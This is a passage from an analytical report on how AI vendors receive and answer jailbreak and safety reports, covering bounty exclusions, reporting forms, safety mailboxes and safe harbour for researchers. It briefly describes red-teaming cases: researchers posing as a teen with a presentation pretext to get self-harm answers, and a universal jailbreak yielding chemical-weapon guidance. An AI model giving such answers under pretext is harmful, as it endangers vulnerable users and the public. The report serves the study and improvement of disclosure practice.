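Even if a jailbreak is serious, a vendor may not want to handle it one report at a time. Kotsovinos and Flynn argue that Google's safety teams need details such as the user's context and the model version to diagnose the problem. The feedback button collects those details automatically. They also argue that the remedy is long-term safety training across the whole model. OpenAI similarly tells people that reports sent to its separate form help its researchers improve the model.

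This argument is strong for everyday failures. A developer learns almost nothing from one false answer about a film's release date, but might learn from ten thousand of them that the model handles dates badly. A button in the product also reaches ordinary users, who would never write a bug report and might not know which model they are using.

This reason is much weaker for a universal jailbreak, because one good report may be enough for the vendor to start work on a filter. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute Google's statement that fixes require long-term effort across disciplines. They also tried the feedback options in Google's product and found that they could complain about a particular response but not describe a jailbreak method. Google might receive a hundred "Offensive/Unsafe" clicks and still not know what the bad answers had in common.

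In its late-2024 review, Google encouraged people to submit detailed reports through its bug hunting programme first, and described the feedback buttons as a further option for journalists, academics and security researchers. Jailbreaks were already ineligible for rewards. Since October 2025, Google has told researchers to report jailbreaks through the feedback button, not the reward programme.

Vendors do need technical details, but a form could collect them as well. In 2024 Google planned to explore safe ways to gather the information needed to reproduce bugs while protecting users' privacy. If Google can attach the model version to a click, it can presumably attach it to a written report.

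### "Cannot consistently be reproduced"

Meta gives poor reproducibility as a reason for exclusion, and Google describes how this affects a triage team. Sometimes even a well-written report with a clear video is not enough to reproduce a problem. A problem can disappear and return as Google adjusts a model. Even with an identical setup, the team can't tell whether it is making a mistake, the report is wrong, or the failure happens only about once in a hundred attempts.

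That last possibility is slow to check by hand. If attempts are independent and each succeeds 1% of the time, a triager needs about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. At the 50% success rate that OpenAI's safety bounty requires for agent hijacks, five attempts give a 97% chance. A threshold therefore saves the vendor a lot of work, though a script could easily make 300 attempts.

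*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* criticises the 50% threshold as far too high, because a terrorist group needs a jailbreak to work only once. The criticism has some merit, since an attacker who tries a hundred times at a 1% success rate has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, unless the vendor notices the attempts and closes the account. OpenAI does accept exploits that work only some of the time if the result is serious enough, but the researcher has to show that the result was not a fluke.

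Randomness also can't explain why vendors treat jailbreaks differently from other attacks on models. Prompt injections depend on the same unpredictable models, and Google accepts reports of them. In the first year that Google paid for generative AI bugs, it received more than 140 reports, and about one in six led a product team to take protective action. Google described that rate as similar to the rate across all its bug bounties. Jailbreaks were out of scope, so the rate doesn't measure how useful jailbreak reports would have been, but it suggests that a triage team can handle models that give a different answer each time.

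### "No measurable security impact"

This is the most common reason in the survey by Piao and colleagues, and the heading uses Asana's wording. Amazon similarly says that some problems with a model's answers have "no clear application security impact" and treats them as matters of responsible AI use. Vendors are usually right about this by the test of confidentiality, integrity and availability.

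But this is largely a matter of definition. The finder learns that the security team measures a different kind of harm, but not whether anyone at the company measures this one. Google's abuse programme measures it with a table that sets rewards by the probability of an attack and its impact, which includes privacy violations, financial loss, other harm to users and the number of people at risk. Google said in 2024 that it would fund selected researchers to study jailbreaks, partly to develop objective ways to classify their impact.

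Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that in 2026 Anthropic published a Cyber Jailbreak Severity framework, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Google has therefore helped develop a way to grade the severity of a kind of problem that it excludes from its own bounty. The framework covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, and a scale for biological or chemical weapons would need different experts. Still, it is now hard to argue that nobody can measure the impact of a jailbreak.

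Jailbreaks can have measurable consequences for the vendor too. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that the US government shut down access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch because of an alleged jailbreak for cyberattacks. The jailbreak was reportedly narrow, so a bounty limited to universal jailbreaks might not have covered it.

Several vendors give the related reason that the model is behaving normally. The travel company Skyscanner calls some issues "acceptable behavior from LLM models" (large language models), and GitHub accepts certain low risks as a trade-off between security and usability. This reason is fair when the vendor has deliberately allowed the behaviour. For example, a coding assistant probably can't be useful without sometimes producing imperfect code. The reason fits a jailbreak poorly, because the model is then giving an answer that the vendor built safeguards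 to prevent.

### Is it a vulnerability, and does it deserve an answer?

OpenAI ends its list of excluded model issues by saying that people may not report them through Bugcrowd and will not be paid for them. Whether a problem is a security vulnerability is a separate question from whether a report of it should be tracked and answered. Most of the vendors' arguments concern only the first question, or payment, so they don't show that these reports matter less or need no reply, though a reader could easily take OpenAI's statements that way.

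People reasonably disagree about the first. Piao and colleagues describe a view on which existing policies already cover AI, because what matters is whether an attack violates a security property, however it works. On this view, the main novelty is that people expect AI vendors to prevent more kinds of harm. Nobody expects the maker of a spell-checker to stop it from correcting the spelling in an abusive letter. The comparison helps only up to a point, because a spell-checker doesn't supply the ideas in the letter, and its maker hasn't promised to block abusive ones. CERT/CC took the opposite view when it treated Kuszmar's jailbreak, which evaded ChatGPT's safety rules, as a vulnerability.

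A vendor can handle a report properly without settling whether the problem is a security bug. Duplicates are a problem when only the first reporter gets paid, but the vendor can still acknowledge later reports. The prospect of endless jailbreaks is a reason to limit rewards. If a result doesn't repeat reliably, the vendor has more reason to reply, because the finder may know which setting or earlier message affected it. Google's triagers could at least have asked the finder whether they were making a mistake when they tried to reproduce the result.

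The best argument against answering everyone is volume. Popular chatbots have hundreds of millions of users, and security teams already struggle with the number of low-quality reports they receive. No company can have an expert respond to every thumbs-down, so it would need a threshold for personal replies. The obvious candidates are reports that describe a reusable method or show the chatbot giving real help with serious violence. Most reports of false answers would not qualify. Vendors should probably make an exception for falsehoods about real people, because the person concerned needs a correction however rare the error is.

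Vendors may also have a reason that they don't state. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that some companies prefer not to acknowledge jailbreak reports because a record of known risks could help someone who later sues for negligence, a concern that legal scholars raised in 2024. To show that AI companies worry about liability, they cite OpenAI's support in April 2026 for a bill to limit liability for mass harm from frontier AI, a position OpenAI later walked back. This evidence makes the motive plausible but is far from showing that it determines how any company handles reports. Leaving a report unanswered also doesn't avoid creating a record, because the message to the safety mailbox is itself a record.

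Anthropic has twice invited reports of jailbreaks without promising a bounty. In May 2025 it opened a public form for universal jailbreaks, gave people a specific biological weapons question to test, and promised to contact them within seven days if their submissions succeeded. It did not promise payment, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*. In 2026 it set up an unpaid programme for jailbreaks that get Claude Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks. Anyone can submit without signing an NDA, and researchers may publish their findings once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic.

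## What happens to a report sent through a separate channel

Vendors explain how to report a model problem in far more detail than they explain what they do with the report afterwards. In the few documented tests, people who reported a problem nearly always got an automatic receipt or no reply. All of these tests were run by campaigners and researchers who want the system changed, and each covered only one vendor, so the results can't show how often reports go unanswered.

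### Web forms

OpenAI has several web forms for complaints about its models, and a researcher can easily pick the wrong one. On its bounty page, OpenAI directs jailbreak reports to a form called model behaviour feedback, but it doesn't say there which team reads them first or whether anyone replies.

OpenAI has another form, for feedback on chat models, where it asks for examples of answers that did not meet the user's expectations. Anyone who fills it in agrees that OpenAI may use the data for training and evaluations. A researcher who describes a jailbreak there may give OpenAI a useful test case and never get a reply.

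An undated post on OpenAI's community forum, *About Jailbreaks/Safety Bypasses reports*, complains that people who send a comprehensive report through the model behaviour form will probably not hear back. The writer suggests that OpenAI's reviewers assign each report a standard status, such as duplicate, inaccurate or already resolved, and that the system automatically send it to the reporter. The list has no status for a report that is correct but still unresolved, which is probably the usual state of a good jailbreak report. Another user replied that many of these problems are research questions with no quick fix, which is much the same argument OpenAI makes.

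The third form, OpenAI's *Report Content*, is for content that may be illegal or break OpenAI's policies. The reporter gives a link to the content where possible. If they think it is illegal, OpenAI asks them to explain why in detail, preferably naming the law, and warns that it may not be able to act without enough information. OpenAI treats the report as confidential between itself and the reporter, and says the reporter should receive a confirmation message. If it takes action over a policy violation, it notifies the content's owner.

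These rules make sense when a user has published something objectionable, such as a shared conversation or a custom version of ChatGPT. They work poorly for jailbreaks, because a researcher who reports an answer from their own session is also the closest thing to that answer's content owner.

OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, updated in May 2026, lists what the company may do about a violation: warn users or restrict their accounts, stop people sharing content, block search results, hide custom versions of ChatGPT and remove forum posts. None of these would change how the model answers the next person who uses a reported jailbreak. OpenAI may well pass such reports to the people who train the model, but it doesn't list this as an outcome. It aims to review reports as quickly as possible and to tell reporters about any enforcement "as appropriate", so it doesn't commit to telling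 them anything.

### Report Content and the Bugcrowd form

In a survey of reporting systems, Longpre and colleagues compared Report Content with the Bugcrowd form OpenAI uses for security bugs. They examined the Bugcrowd form in September 2025 and Report Content in January 2026.

| | Report Content | Bugcrowd form |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of problem | Safety incidents | Security vulnerabilities |
| Fields to fill in | 12–15 | 7 |
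| Required fields | 6–9 | 4 |
| Kinds of information requested | 8 | 11 |
| Process for sharing and coordinating with others | No | Yes |
| Route to public disclosure | No | Yes |

OpenAI's form for reporting harmful content has about twice as many fields as its form for security bugs, but it covers fewer kinds of information. The number of fields is only a rough guide to quality, since a researcher can put a great deal into one large text box. Longpre and colleagues counted only the information explicitly requested on a form.

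The last two rows matter more. In the survey, "sharing" means having a process for passing reports to others with a stake in them, such as another affected vendor or a government. If a jailbreak also works on Gemini, a researcher who uses Report Content can't assume that Google will hear about it. OpenAI may still tell Google through an information-sharing agreement that both companies take part in, brokered by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to publish how much they use the agreement.

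The public disclosure row shows whether the process includes a way to make the problem public. Organisations that receive reports told Longpre and colleagues that they urgently need to know whether the finder has already published or is about to, because this affects which reports they handle first. Of the systems surveyed, only those of CERT/CC and Google's AI bounty include this question. A researcher using OpenAI's Report Content could say that a jailbreak will be on social media the next day, but would have to volunteer that information.

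Neither OpenAI form gives guidance on reporting child sexual abuse material. This is dangerous because a person who attaches such an image as evidence may be committing a crime.

The comparison may not apply to jailbreak researchers. Longpre and colleagues surveyed the Report Content form, but the bounty page sends jailbreak researchers to the model behaviour form. The two forms could differ in their fields and in what OpenAI does with the reports.

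People who report a jailbreak, hallucination or policy bypass to OpenAI won't get a CVE number, whichever form they use, because OpenAI's CVE policy excludes these problems. OpenAI encourages people to report AI safety issues through dedicated channels. The exclusion changes little for ChatGPT, because OpenAI generally doesn't assign CVE numbers to problems on its own servers anyway. It could matter more for models that people can download, because OpenAI can't recall the copies already in use. A public number would help the companies running those copies check whether their own filters stop the attack.

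### Twenty reports to OpenAI

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, ran the largest test of Report Content, described in *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. In September 2025, its researchers opened a ChatGPT account, posing as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin. They held two conversations, one about suicide and self-harm and the other about eating disorders. When the chatbot did not readily comply, they sometimes told it the material was for a presentation.

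The next day they reported the 20 most harmful answers one by one under the category for violence and self-harm. They then watched the girl's inbox for two weeks. One reply arrived, seven days after the reports. It did not identify the report it was answering, address the harmful answers or offer a next step.

This is poor service, particularly since, as far as OpenAI knew, the account belonged to a child. But "19 out of 20" makes the test sound larger than it was. The reports all came from one account on one day and concerned only two conversations, so OpenAI's system may have grouped them as a single complaint. OpenAI may also have meant its reply to cover all 20, since it didn't mention any specific report. CCDH also couldn't see whether anyone at OpenAI had read the reports or used them to change the model.

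The missing confirmations are harder to excuse. OpenAI says on the form that the reporter should get a message confirming that the report arrived. Software can send that message, and OpenAI should have sent one for each report or one that clearly covered them all.

*ChatGPT's reporting system fails to protect child users, advocacy group warns* (Brandstätter, 2025) says that CCDH's findings came out in late October 2025, while the European Commission was considering whether to place ChatGPT under the EU Digital Services Act's stricter rules for search engines that pose a systemic risk. Article 16 of the Act requires services that host content to confirm receipt of a notice about illegal content and tell the sender their decision. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* offers a form for such notices and says that a report may lead to removal or restriction of the content. However, Article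 16 covers illegal content, and CCDH described the ChatGPT answers in its findings as harmful. A person who reports a dangerous but lawful answer may have no right to a decision.

The Act has also made OpenAI publish figures on the notices it received from EU users, including median times in hours. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains the spreadsheets that contain them. These figures are probably the closest thing to public statistics on how OpenAI handles complaints about ChatGPT's answers, but they give little information about jailbreaks. OpenAI groups the notices by the kind of violation the reporter alleged, so a jailbreak that produced bomb instructions would presumably appear under violence, alongside complaints unrelated to jailbreaks.

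For a broad category, OpenAI reports the median of the subcategories' median times, without weighting them by the number of reports. If one subcategory had 1,000 reports with a median of one hour and another had ten reports with a median of 99 hours, the category's median would be 50 hours, even though nearly all the reports were in the subcategory with the one-hour median. The times also measure how long OpenAI took to act, not how long it took to answer the reporter, so OpenAI could have an excellent median even if CCDH received almost no replies.

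### Safety mailboxes

By email, a reporter can explain a method at length, attach transcripts, list the models the method works on and say when they intend to publish. For a universal jailbreak, this is much better than a form that asks for a link to the content and the law it breaks.

Vendors usually give little guidance on what to write in these reports. Anthropic asks people who email its safety address about a jailbreak to include enough detail to replicate the problem. For security bugs, it lists the information it wants, including the type and severity of the flaw, scripts and screenshots.

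xAI devoted a single sentence of its security.txt file to model safety, naming its AI Safety team as the recipient. The same file advised people who report security bugs to think through the attack scenario and give enough information to make follow-up questions unnecessary. It also set out what they could earn, from $250 for a minor bug to $20,000 for a critical one. A researcher could reasonably follow the same writing advice when emailing the safety team, but xAI didn't promise that anyone there would assess the result.

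Anthropic's promises to people who email its safety address are less clear. In its policy on technical vulnerabilities, Anthropic says it will acknowledge a submission within three business days, take all good-faith reports seriously and make its best efforts to keep the reporter updated. That policy excludes problems with the content of a model's responses, so someone who emails the safety address may get the same treatment, but can't count on it.

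GitHub and Cohere also have addresses for safety reports. Dropbox sends people to the model's developer, which may know nothing about how Dropbox set up the model.

Barton-Cooper tested xAI's mailbox in October 2025 by reporting a universal jailbreak. The email contained screenshots of several extremely harmful answers, including redacted evidence that the model had given clear, step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon capable of mass destruction. He and Gleave wrote in August 2026 that he had received only an automated response.

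The automated response shows only that the email arrived. xAI's safety team might still have read it and blocked the jailbreak without telling the sender. This is also just one email, described by someone who wants vendors to change their practice. Even so, the claim was about as serious as a jailbreak report can be, and a competent triager would at least have wanted to ask about the redacted parts.

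The redaction shows a practical problem with safety mailboxes. A responsible researcher shouldn't put working instructions for a chemical weapon in an ordinary email to an address whose readers they don't know. They would normally send a summary, wait for a reply and then agree on a safe way to hand over the rest. If the vendor never replies, it doesn't get the rest and may be unable to reproduce the problem. Anthropic asks for enough detail to replicate an issue, which creates a similar difficulty if the researcher thinks the first email must include that detail.

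### Feedback buttons

The feedback button is the easiest channel to find. In ChatGPT, a user taps the thumbs-down under a message, selects an issue, chooses "Safety or Legal concern" and follows the prompts. OpenAI says its Model Quality team may review reported websites and other content, and may apply filters so that ChatGPT stops relying on unreliable sources. Filtering makes sense when a false answer came from a bad website, but a jailbreak usually needs a different fix, and OpenAI doesn't say which team would provide it.

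Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried two reporting routes in Google's product. The first was the thumbs-down button, where they could label an answer "Offensive/Unsafe" or say that it "Took a harmful action". Google did not acknowledge the report or give them any way to track it. The second was a form for legal complaints, which requires users to explain why the content is unlawful in their country. Google states that submitting the form doesn't guarantee any action. The legal form is poorly suited to jailbreaks because a model's answer can be very dangerous without clearly breaking a local law.

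Google also has a third route, which they don't discuss. According to Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps*, a user on a computer can open the Help panel, click "Report a problem", write their own feedback and add a screenshot. A researcher could describe a universal jailbreak there in a paragraph or two, but it is a strange place to send one, since people presumably use the same panel to complain about broken buttons and slow loading. Google doesn't promise a reply in its instructions, so the criticism about tracking probably applies here too.

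Google says that specially trained teams review this feedback along with the related conversation and files, and that human review is necessary for identifying and addressing the problems users raise. Barton-Cooper and Gleave could not have seen any of this from outside. Their trial shows that Google tells the reporter almost nothing, but it can't show whether the report did any good.

A click can also send more than the user realises. Google's *What happens when you send feedback*, which describes the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in Gemini Notebook, says that Google collects the associated prompts, sources, uploads and outputs. This includes any Gemini chats in the notebook, even if the user has switched off their activity history. An engineer would want all of this to reproduce a failure, but a researcher may not want to share weeks of unpublished work to report one bad answer.

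### Why reporters hear nothing

The best-documented outcome is that vendors treat many of these reports as data for improving their products. OpenAI asks for consent to use feedback in training and evaluations, and Google says that thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback helps it improve the product. According to Mistral AI's *How can I report harmful or illegal content?*, anyone who reports content to the French developer gives the company the right to use it to improve its services, for example to help stop them from generating such illegal content again.

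A security team normally opens a ticket for each bug, and someone has to close it. A training team can add a bad answer to a dataset with thousands of others without making a separate decision about it, so there may be no decision to send the reporter. This probably explains most of the silence after a thumbs-down. It explains much less about CCDH's missing receipts, because OpenAI offers Report Content for getting decisions on particular content. It also doesn't explain why xAI would ignore a written report of a reusable method.

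Volume could be a problem for written reports as well as for feedback clicks. Security researchers told Longpre and colleagues that a reporting system could fill up with near-copies that differ only slightly in the prompt or the output. They suggested software that recognises similar reports. It could also tell people when their report was a duplicate, which would answer the forum writer's complaint with little extra work. A safety mailbox probably receives far fewer messages than a feedback button, though none of these vendors seems to publish the number. A report of chemical weapon instructions should have been near the front of xAI's queue, however full the mailbox was.

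Barton-Cooper and Gleave also raise the possibility that safety teams are understaffed or badly organised. They have no staffing figures, but they had to contact people on the relevant teams personally before anyone paid attention to their findings. They cite the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 safety index, which gave SpaceXAI a D- for risk assessment and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+. SpaceXAI's low grade is consistent with a neglected reporting mailbox, but it covers risk assessment as a whole.

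A report may not reach the right person. Developers and other recipients told Longpre and colleagues that they wanted reports to have a clear route to the relevant internal team, which might be security, privacy, user support, safeguards or safety. Piao and colleagues suggest, deliberately oversimplifying, that software engineers receive the ordinary bugs and data scientists receive the AI problems. If that is partly true, some reports reach people who know how to retrain a model but have never had to correspond with an outside researcher.

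Piao and colleagues review research in which ordinary bug hunters, too, complain about slow replies and limited feedback. They also describe an earlier case in which academics told the makers of several commercial language systems about an attack that used invisible changes to text. The academics received little response, and most of the companies had not fixed the problem at the time. Silence therefore has other causes, but a separate channel makes it easier because the vendor has usually promised less.

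Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that companies also stay silent for fear of creating evidence for a negligence suit. That fear may vary between companies, since Anthropic lobbied against the liability bill that OpenAI at first supported. It would explain a missing assessment better than a missing receipt. An automatic receipt adds little legal risk, since the researcher already has a copy of the email, but an internal note in which an employee calls the jailbreak severe and a manager postpones the fix could be very damaging in court. A cautious lawyer might therefore accept receipts but worry about written assessments, which would lead to roughly the response Barton-Cooper got from xAI. An overworked team with an automatic reply would produce the same response, so the test can't show which explanation is right.

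Other behaviour by the vendors suggests that fear of liability isn't the main reason reports go unanswered. OpenAI and Anthropic invite researchers to submit universal jailbreaks through their bounties, and they grade the submissions. Their NDAs keep the findings from the public, but an NDA generally doesn't stop a court from ordering a company to produce its records. With its 2025 public form, Anthropic also promised to contact people whose jailbreaks succeeded. Gleave finds that the developers he deals with listen, although they dispute how severe the findings are, set their own timetable for fixes and don't guarantee that they will act. A company that was mainly afraid of knowing about jailbreaks would be unlikely to do any of this. Poor routing and a habit of treating reports as training data are more likely explanations for most unanswered reports, though a company's lawyers may have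 little reason to push for improvements.

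## Working without pay or clear legal protection

Someone who reports a model problem and hears nothing may also go without payment, credit and an accepted date for publishing. They may lose safe harbour too, meaning the vendor's promise not to take legal action over good-faith research. That is a serious gap because the research often means asking a model for things the vendor forbids.

A vendor can offer legal protection, payment, public credit or permission to publish without offering the others. OpenAI promises safe harbour for research on jailbreaks but excludes the results from its security bounty. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offers $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that gets through all five test questions, but puts all findings under an NDA. Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, has suspended payments because it received too many bad AI-generated reports,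 but still credits people who send valid ones, according to heise's *Due to AI*.

### What a researcher gives up

As of November 2025, OpenAI offered quite different terms for the two kinds of finding:

| | Security bug | Excluded model problem |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Usually $200 to $6,500 | None, apart from rare rewards for academic research |
| Credit | Name in the published advisory, on request | Not promised |
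| First reply | Within three business days, as a target | Not promised |
| Publication | Permission within 90 days, as a target | Unclear |
| Safe harbour | Yes | Yes, if the research follows the policy |

Payment matters most to people who hunt bugs for a living. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used open-source data transfer tool curl, says in Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability reports* that they concentrate on projects that pay. Academics can often turn a jailbreak into a paper instead, so an unpaid channel probably loses professional bug hunters first.

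People who report conventional bugs also have some leverage over credit. Stenberg (2026) writes in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that curl can't simply dismiss its least serious vulnerabilities, because the CVE Program has an appeals process and someone else would then issue the CVE number. Someone who reports a jailbreak would probably lose such an appeal, since few jailbreaks meet the CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability.

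Piao and colleagues found that, even for security reports, vendors' commitments on when they would reply ranged from "within 90 days" to "as soon as possible". Without any commitment, a reporter can't tell when to stop expecting a reply.

The rules on when researchers may publish cause the most confusion. Jailbreak reports go to a separate form, so it is unclear whether OpenAI's 90-day target for authorising publication applies to them, or whom researchers should ask. A researcher who publishes after 90 days would be following ordinary custom but might still break a rule on which their safe harbour depends.

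Some software maintainers now doubt that secrecy helps much. Willy Tarreau, who maintains the load-balancing project HAProxy, argues in Elektroniktidningen's *New problem* that an embargo is pointless for a flaw found with widely available tools, because someone else may publish it the next day. The same is probably true of many jailbreaks, but that is a poor reason to publish one that produces weapon instructions, since the vendor may need far longer than a day to block it.

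### Forbidden questions and closed accounts

A researcher has to ask a chatbot how to make a nerve agent to find out whether it will explain, but the vendor's usage policy generally forbids the question. Breaking that policy also breaks the terms of service, which typically allow the vendor to close the account or take legal action.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that, by early 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often. It describes one case, that of the artist Reid Southen, a co-author of the paper, who had found that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. Such suspensions could quickly cost hundreds of dollars in lost subscriptions, and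 bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open a new account.

For many researchers, losing the account is worse than losing the money, because they need the account for their other work. The threat of suspension can also influence which models they study. Longpre and colleagues thought Meta's Llama models were popular partly because researchers could download them and test them on their own computers, where nobody could suspend an account. Some researchers may have chosen milder attacks than the ones that worried them most.

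The paper acknowledges that this evidence came from informal discussions among people who had gone ahead with such research. It therefore leaves out anyone the rules had already deterred, and it can't show how common suspensions were. The paper also omits most details to protect the researchers' anonymity. Companies have revised their terms since then, so the examples are historical, but the basic conflict between testing safeguards and obeying a usage policy remains.

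Lawsuits seem to be a smaller risk than suspensions. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows civil suits over unauthorised access to a computer, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows them over bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. How far either law applies to attacks on a model is unsettled. Longpre and colleagues describe legal action against ordinary security researchers, but only suspensions for AI researchers. They also note that when the *New York Times* sued OpenAI, the company sought dismissal by alleging that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking, which could concern a cautious university lawyer.

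A vendor can promise not to sue researchers, but it can't promise that prosecutors won't charge them. In 2022 the US Justice Department said that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. The policy covers testing for a "security flaw or vulnerability", and a chatbot's harmful answer may be neither. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal officer, says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". Cohen and Sherrets write in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure* that HackerOne has urged the department to extend it. Even a wider policy might not cover all AI research, since in some places it is a crime to generate certain images for any purpose.

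### When safe harbour depends on scope

Piao and colleagues found safe harbour in 67% of policies that mention AI and 18% of the rest. Together, that is about 54 of the 264 vendors surveyed, or roughly a fifth.

The 67% is also easy to misread, because a policy may mention AI only to exclude it, and Piao and colleagues don't report how many of the clauses protect research on excluded problems. In early 2024, Longpre and colleagues found that AI developers' safe harbours mostly covered traditional security issues, such as unauthorised access to accounts.

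GitHub's clause is fairly typical. It treats research consistent with the company's bounty policy as authorised, and it waives conflicting site rules for the "sole and limited purpose" of security research under the programme. Its copyright waiver covers applications within the programme's scope. GitHub accepts reports of insecure patterns in Copilot's suggestions at a safety mailbox outside the bounty programme, so it is doubtful whether the clause protects researchers who look for them. GitHub also reserves the sole right to decide whether someone who breaks the policy acted in good faith, though it invites researchers to ask first and counts doing so in their favour.

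Anthropic's disclosure policy might also leave jailbreak researchers without clear legal protection. CyberScoop reports that it defines good-faith research as testing "for the sole purpose" of identifying a reportable vulnerability. Problems with the content of Claude's answers are not reportable under that policy, so someone looking for jailbreaks might not meet the definition, even though Anthropic asks for jailbreak reports at another address. Anthropic is unlikely to sue someone over research it invited, but that person would have to rely on the company's goodwill, while a security researcher could point to a written promise.

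OpenAI removes most of this doubt by extending its safe harbour to research on model problems. It also says the bounty policy overrides any conflicting agreement, which should help researchers whose questions break the usage rules. The ordinary testing rules still apply, and OpenAI denies safe harbour to anyone who makes threats. One point is still unclear, because OpenAI tells researchers to use Bugcrowd for communication about vulnerabilities but forbids them to report model issues there. Using the separate form is presumably enough, but OpenAI could easily confirm this.

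### The proposals of 2024 and 2025

OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" partly in response to an early draft of the 2024 paper by Longpre and colleagues. They thought the new wording still left some ambiguity.

The paper asked companies for two commitments. In a legal safe harbour, the vendor would promise not to sue anyone who does good-faith research and follows the vendor's disclosure rules. It would also waive any terms that forbid the research. Both commitments would cover any behaviour that the usage policy prohibits, including jailbreaks. Vendors would no longer have the final say on who had acted in good faith, which Meta and Anthropic had at the time.

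The second commitment was a technical safe harbour, which would protect researchers from losing their accounts, because a legal promise is little use to someone who can no longer log in. Longpre and colleagues proposed that universities or other trusted organisations approve researchers in advance, or that vendors offer a transparent appeals process and reinstate wrongly suspended accounts. In early 2024 they found evidence of an appeals process at only three of the seven companies they examined (OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney).

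One objection is that criminals would claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on a person's conduct, judged afterwards, so someone who used or sold a weapon recipe would get none. This is a good answer for lawsuits, where a court has time to look at the evidence, but it is weaker for account closures, where the vendor sees only a stream of alarming questions and may have to act within minutes. Longpre and colleagues recognise this difficulty, so they suggest approval in advance or a review after a suspension.

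A year later, 34 authors from 24 organisations published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). According to Longpre and Appel's summary, the paper proposes that researchers submit flaws on a standard form. Vendors would not take legal action unless they had evidence that the researcher broke their rules, so a researcher would not have to prove good intentions. Vendors would also run dedicated programmes for AI flaws that cover more than security and offer rewards. Researchers could report anonymously and still take part while the vendor reproduces and fixes the problem. A new coordination centre would pass each report to every company affected.

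At that time, no major developer of foundation models offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluators, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025).

### A standard text from HackerOne

HackerOne staff helped write the 2025 paper, and in January 2026 the company turned part of it into a product, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor (HackerOne, 2026). This is a standard text for companies that use HackerOne's platform. A company that adopts it recognises good-faith AI research as authorised, agrees not to take legal action, grants limited exemptions from its terms of service and supports the researcher if a third party brings a claim. In its guide for customers, HackerOne says the text covers safety bypasses and unintended outputs, which many security policies exclude.

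The guide also answers a complaint from 2024. It says a company should not decide by itself whether a researcher acted in good faith, and can't withdraw the protection retroactively. If the company and the researcher disagree, the guide says they should look to common practice in security research.

HackerOne recommends its AI safe harbour text to customers, but they have to opt in. Its older safe harbour for conventional security research is on by default in new programmes. Companies that adopt the AI text get a badge on their programme page. HackerOne named no adopters when it announced the text. It listed Anthropic as a customer, but that doesn't show that Anthropic has adopted the text. OpenAI uses Bugcrowd for its bounty and Google runs its own programme, so neither would get the text through HackerOne's settings.

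Adopting the safe harbour doesn't change a programme's scope, so a company could protect people who look for jailbreaks and still refuse to accept, answer or pay for their reports. The safe harbour applies only to AI systems that the company owns or controls, and many products run on another company's model. A travel site whose chatbot works this way probably couldn't authorise anyone to test the underlying model.

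HackerOne's announcement doesn't mention an appeals process or the restoration of suspended accounts. The exemption from terms of service might protect a researcher's account in principle, but if an automated filter closes it anyway, the researcher would need to reach a person who can reopen it.

Other parts of the proposals have had mixed success. OpenAI (2026) may reroute reports between its security and safety bounties, so a researcher who picks the wrong one does not have to start again, though neither accepts jailbreaks. Longpre and colleagues had hoped that independent organisations would take over choosing outside testers, but CyberScoop reports that OpenAI still chooses the members of its network. Some of those testers may work as little as five to ten hours a year.

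### Should vendors pay?

Rewards can bring in useful reports fairly cheaply. Between April 2019 and January 2026, curl's bounty program paid a little over $100,000 for reports of 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, or about $1,150 each. Piao and colleagues cite earlier research that found bounties increase the number of reports, often at a lower cost than a company's own security work.

Someone who finds a flaw can also sell or publish it instead of reporting it for a reward. The Italian startup Bynario found a macOS flaw that could give an attacker full control of a computer. Its chief executive estimated the flaw's black-market value at $100,000 to $200,000, according to The Decoder's *A real macOS flaw worth $200K went unreported*. A jailbreak may have no comparable buyer, partly because so many are available for free. People who find jailbreaks are probably more tempted to publish them at once,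 since a striking screenshot brings attention and an unpaid reporting channel gives them little reason to wait.

Longpre and Appel say that many researchers don't report the flaws they find, or tell only one of the developers affected. They blame the lack of legal protection and of a system for sharing reports. They propose rewards, among other remedies, but payment alone might not persuade someone who fears losing an account.

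The case against paying has become stronger as AI has made reports easier to produce. Michael Daniel, head of the industry group Cyber Threat Alliance, told Computer Weekly that bounties once compensated hunters for their effort and skill. AI tools reduce the effort and skill needed, but the vendor still needs experts to check the results. Daniel advises lowering the reward. Katie Moussouris, who set up Microsoft's first bounties, thinks even a modest payment is enough incentive for "low-cost AI labour".

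### What happened when curl stopped paying

Stenberg agreed with some of this when he closed curl's bounty at the end of January 2026. He wrote in his blog post *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that more than 15% of submissions had once identified real vulnerabilities, but the share fell below 5% in 2025. The rest included long, plausible reports of flaws that an AI had made up. According to Computer Weekly, curl once received seven reports in 16 hours, and none identified a vulnerability.

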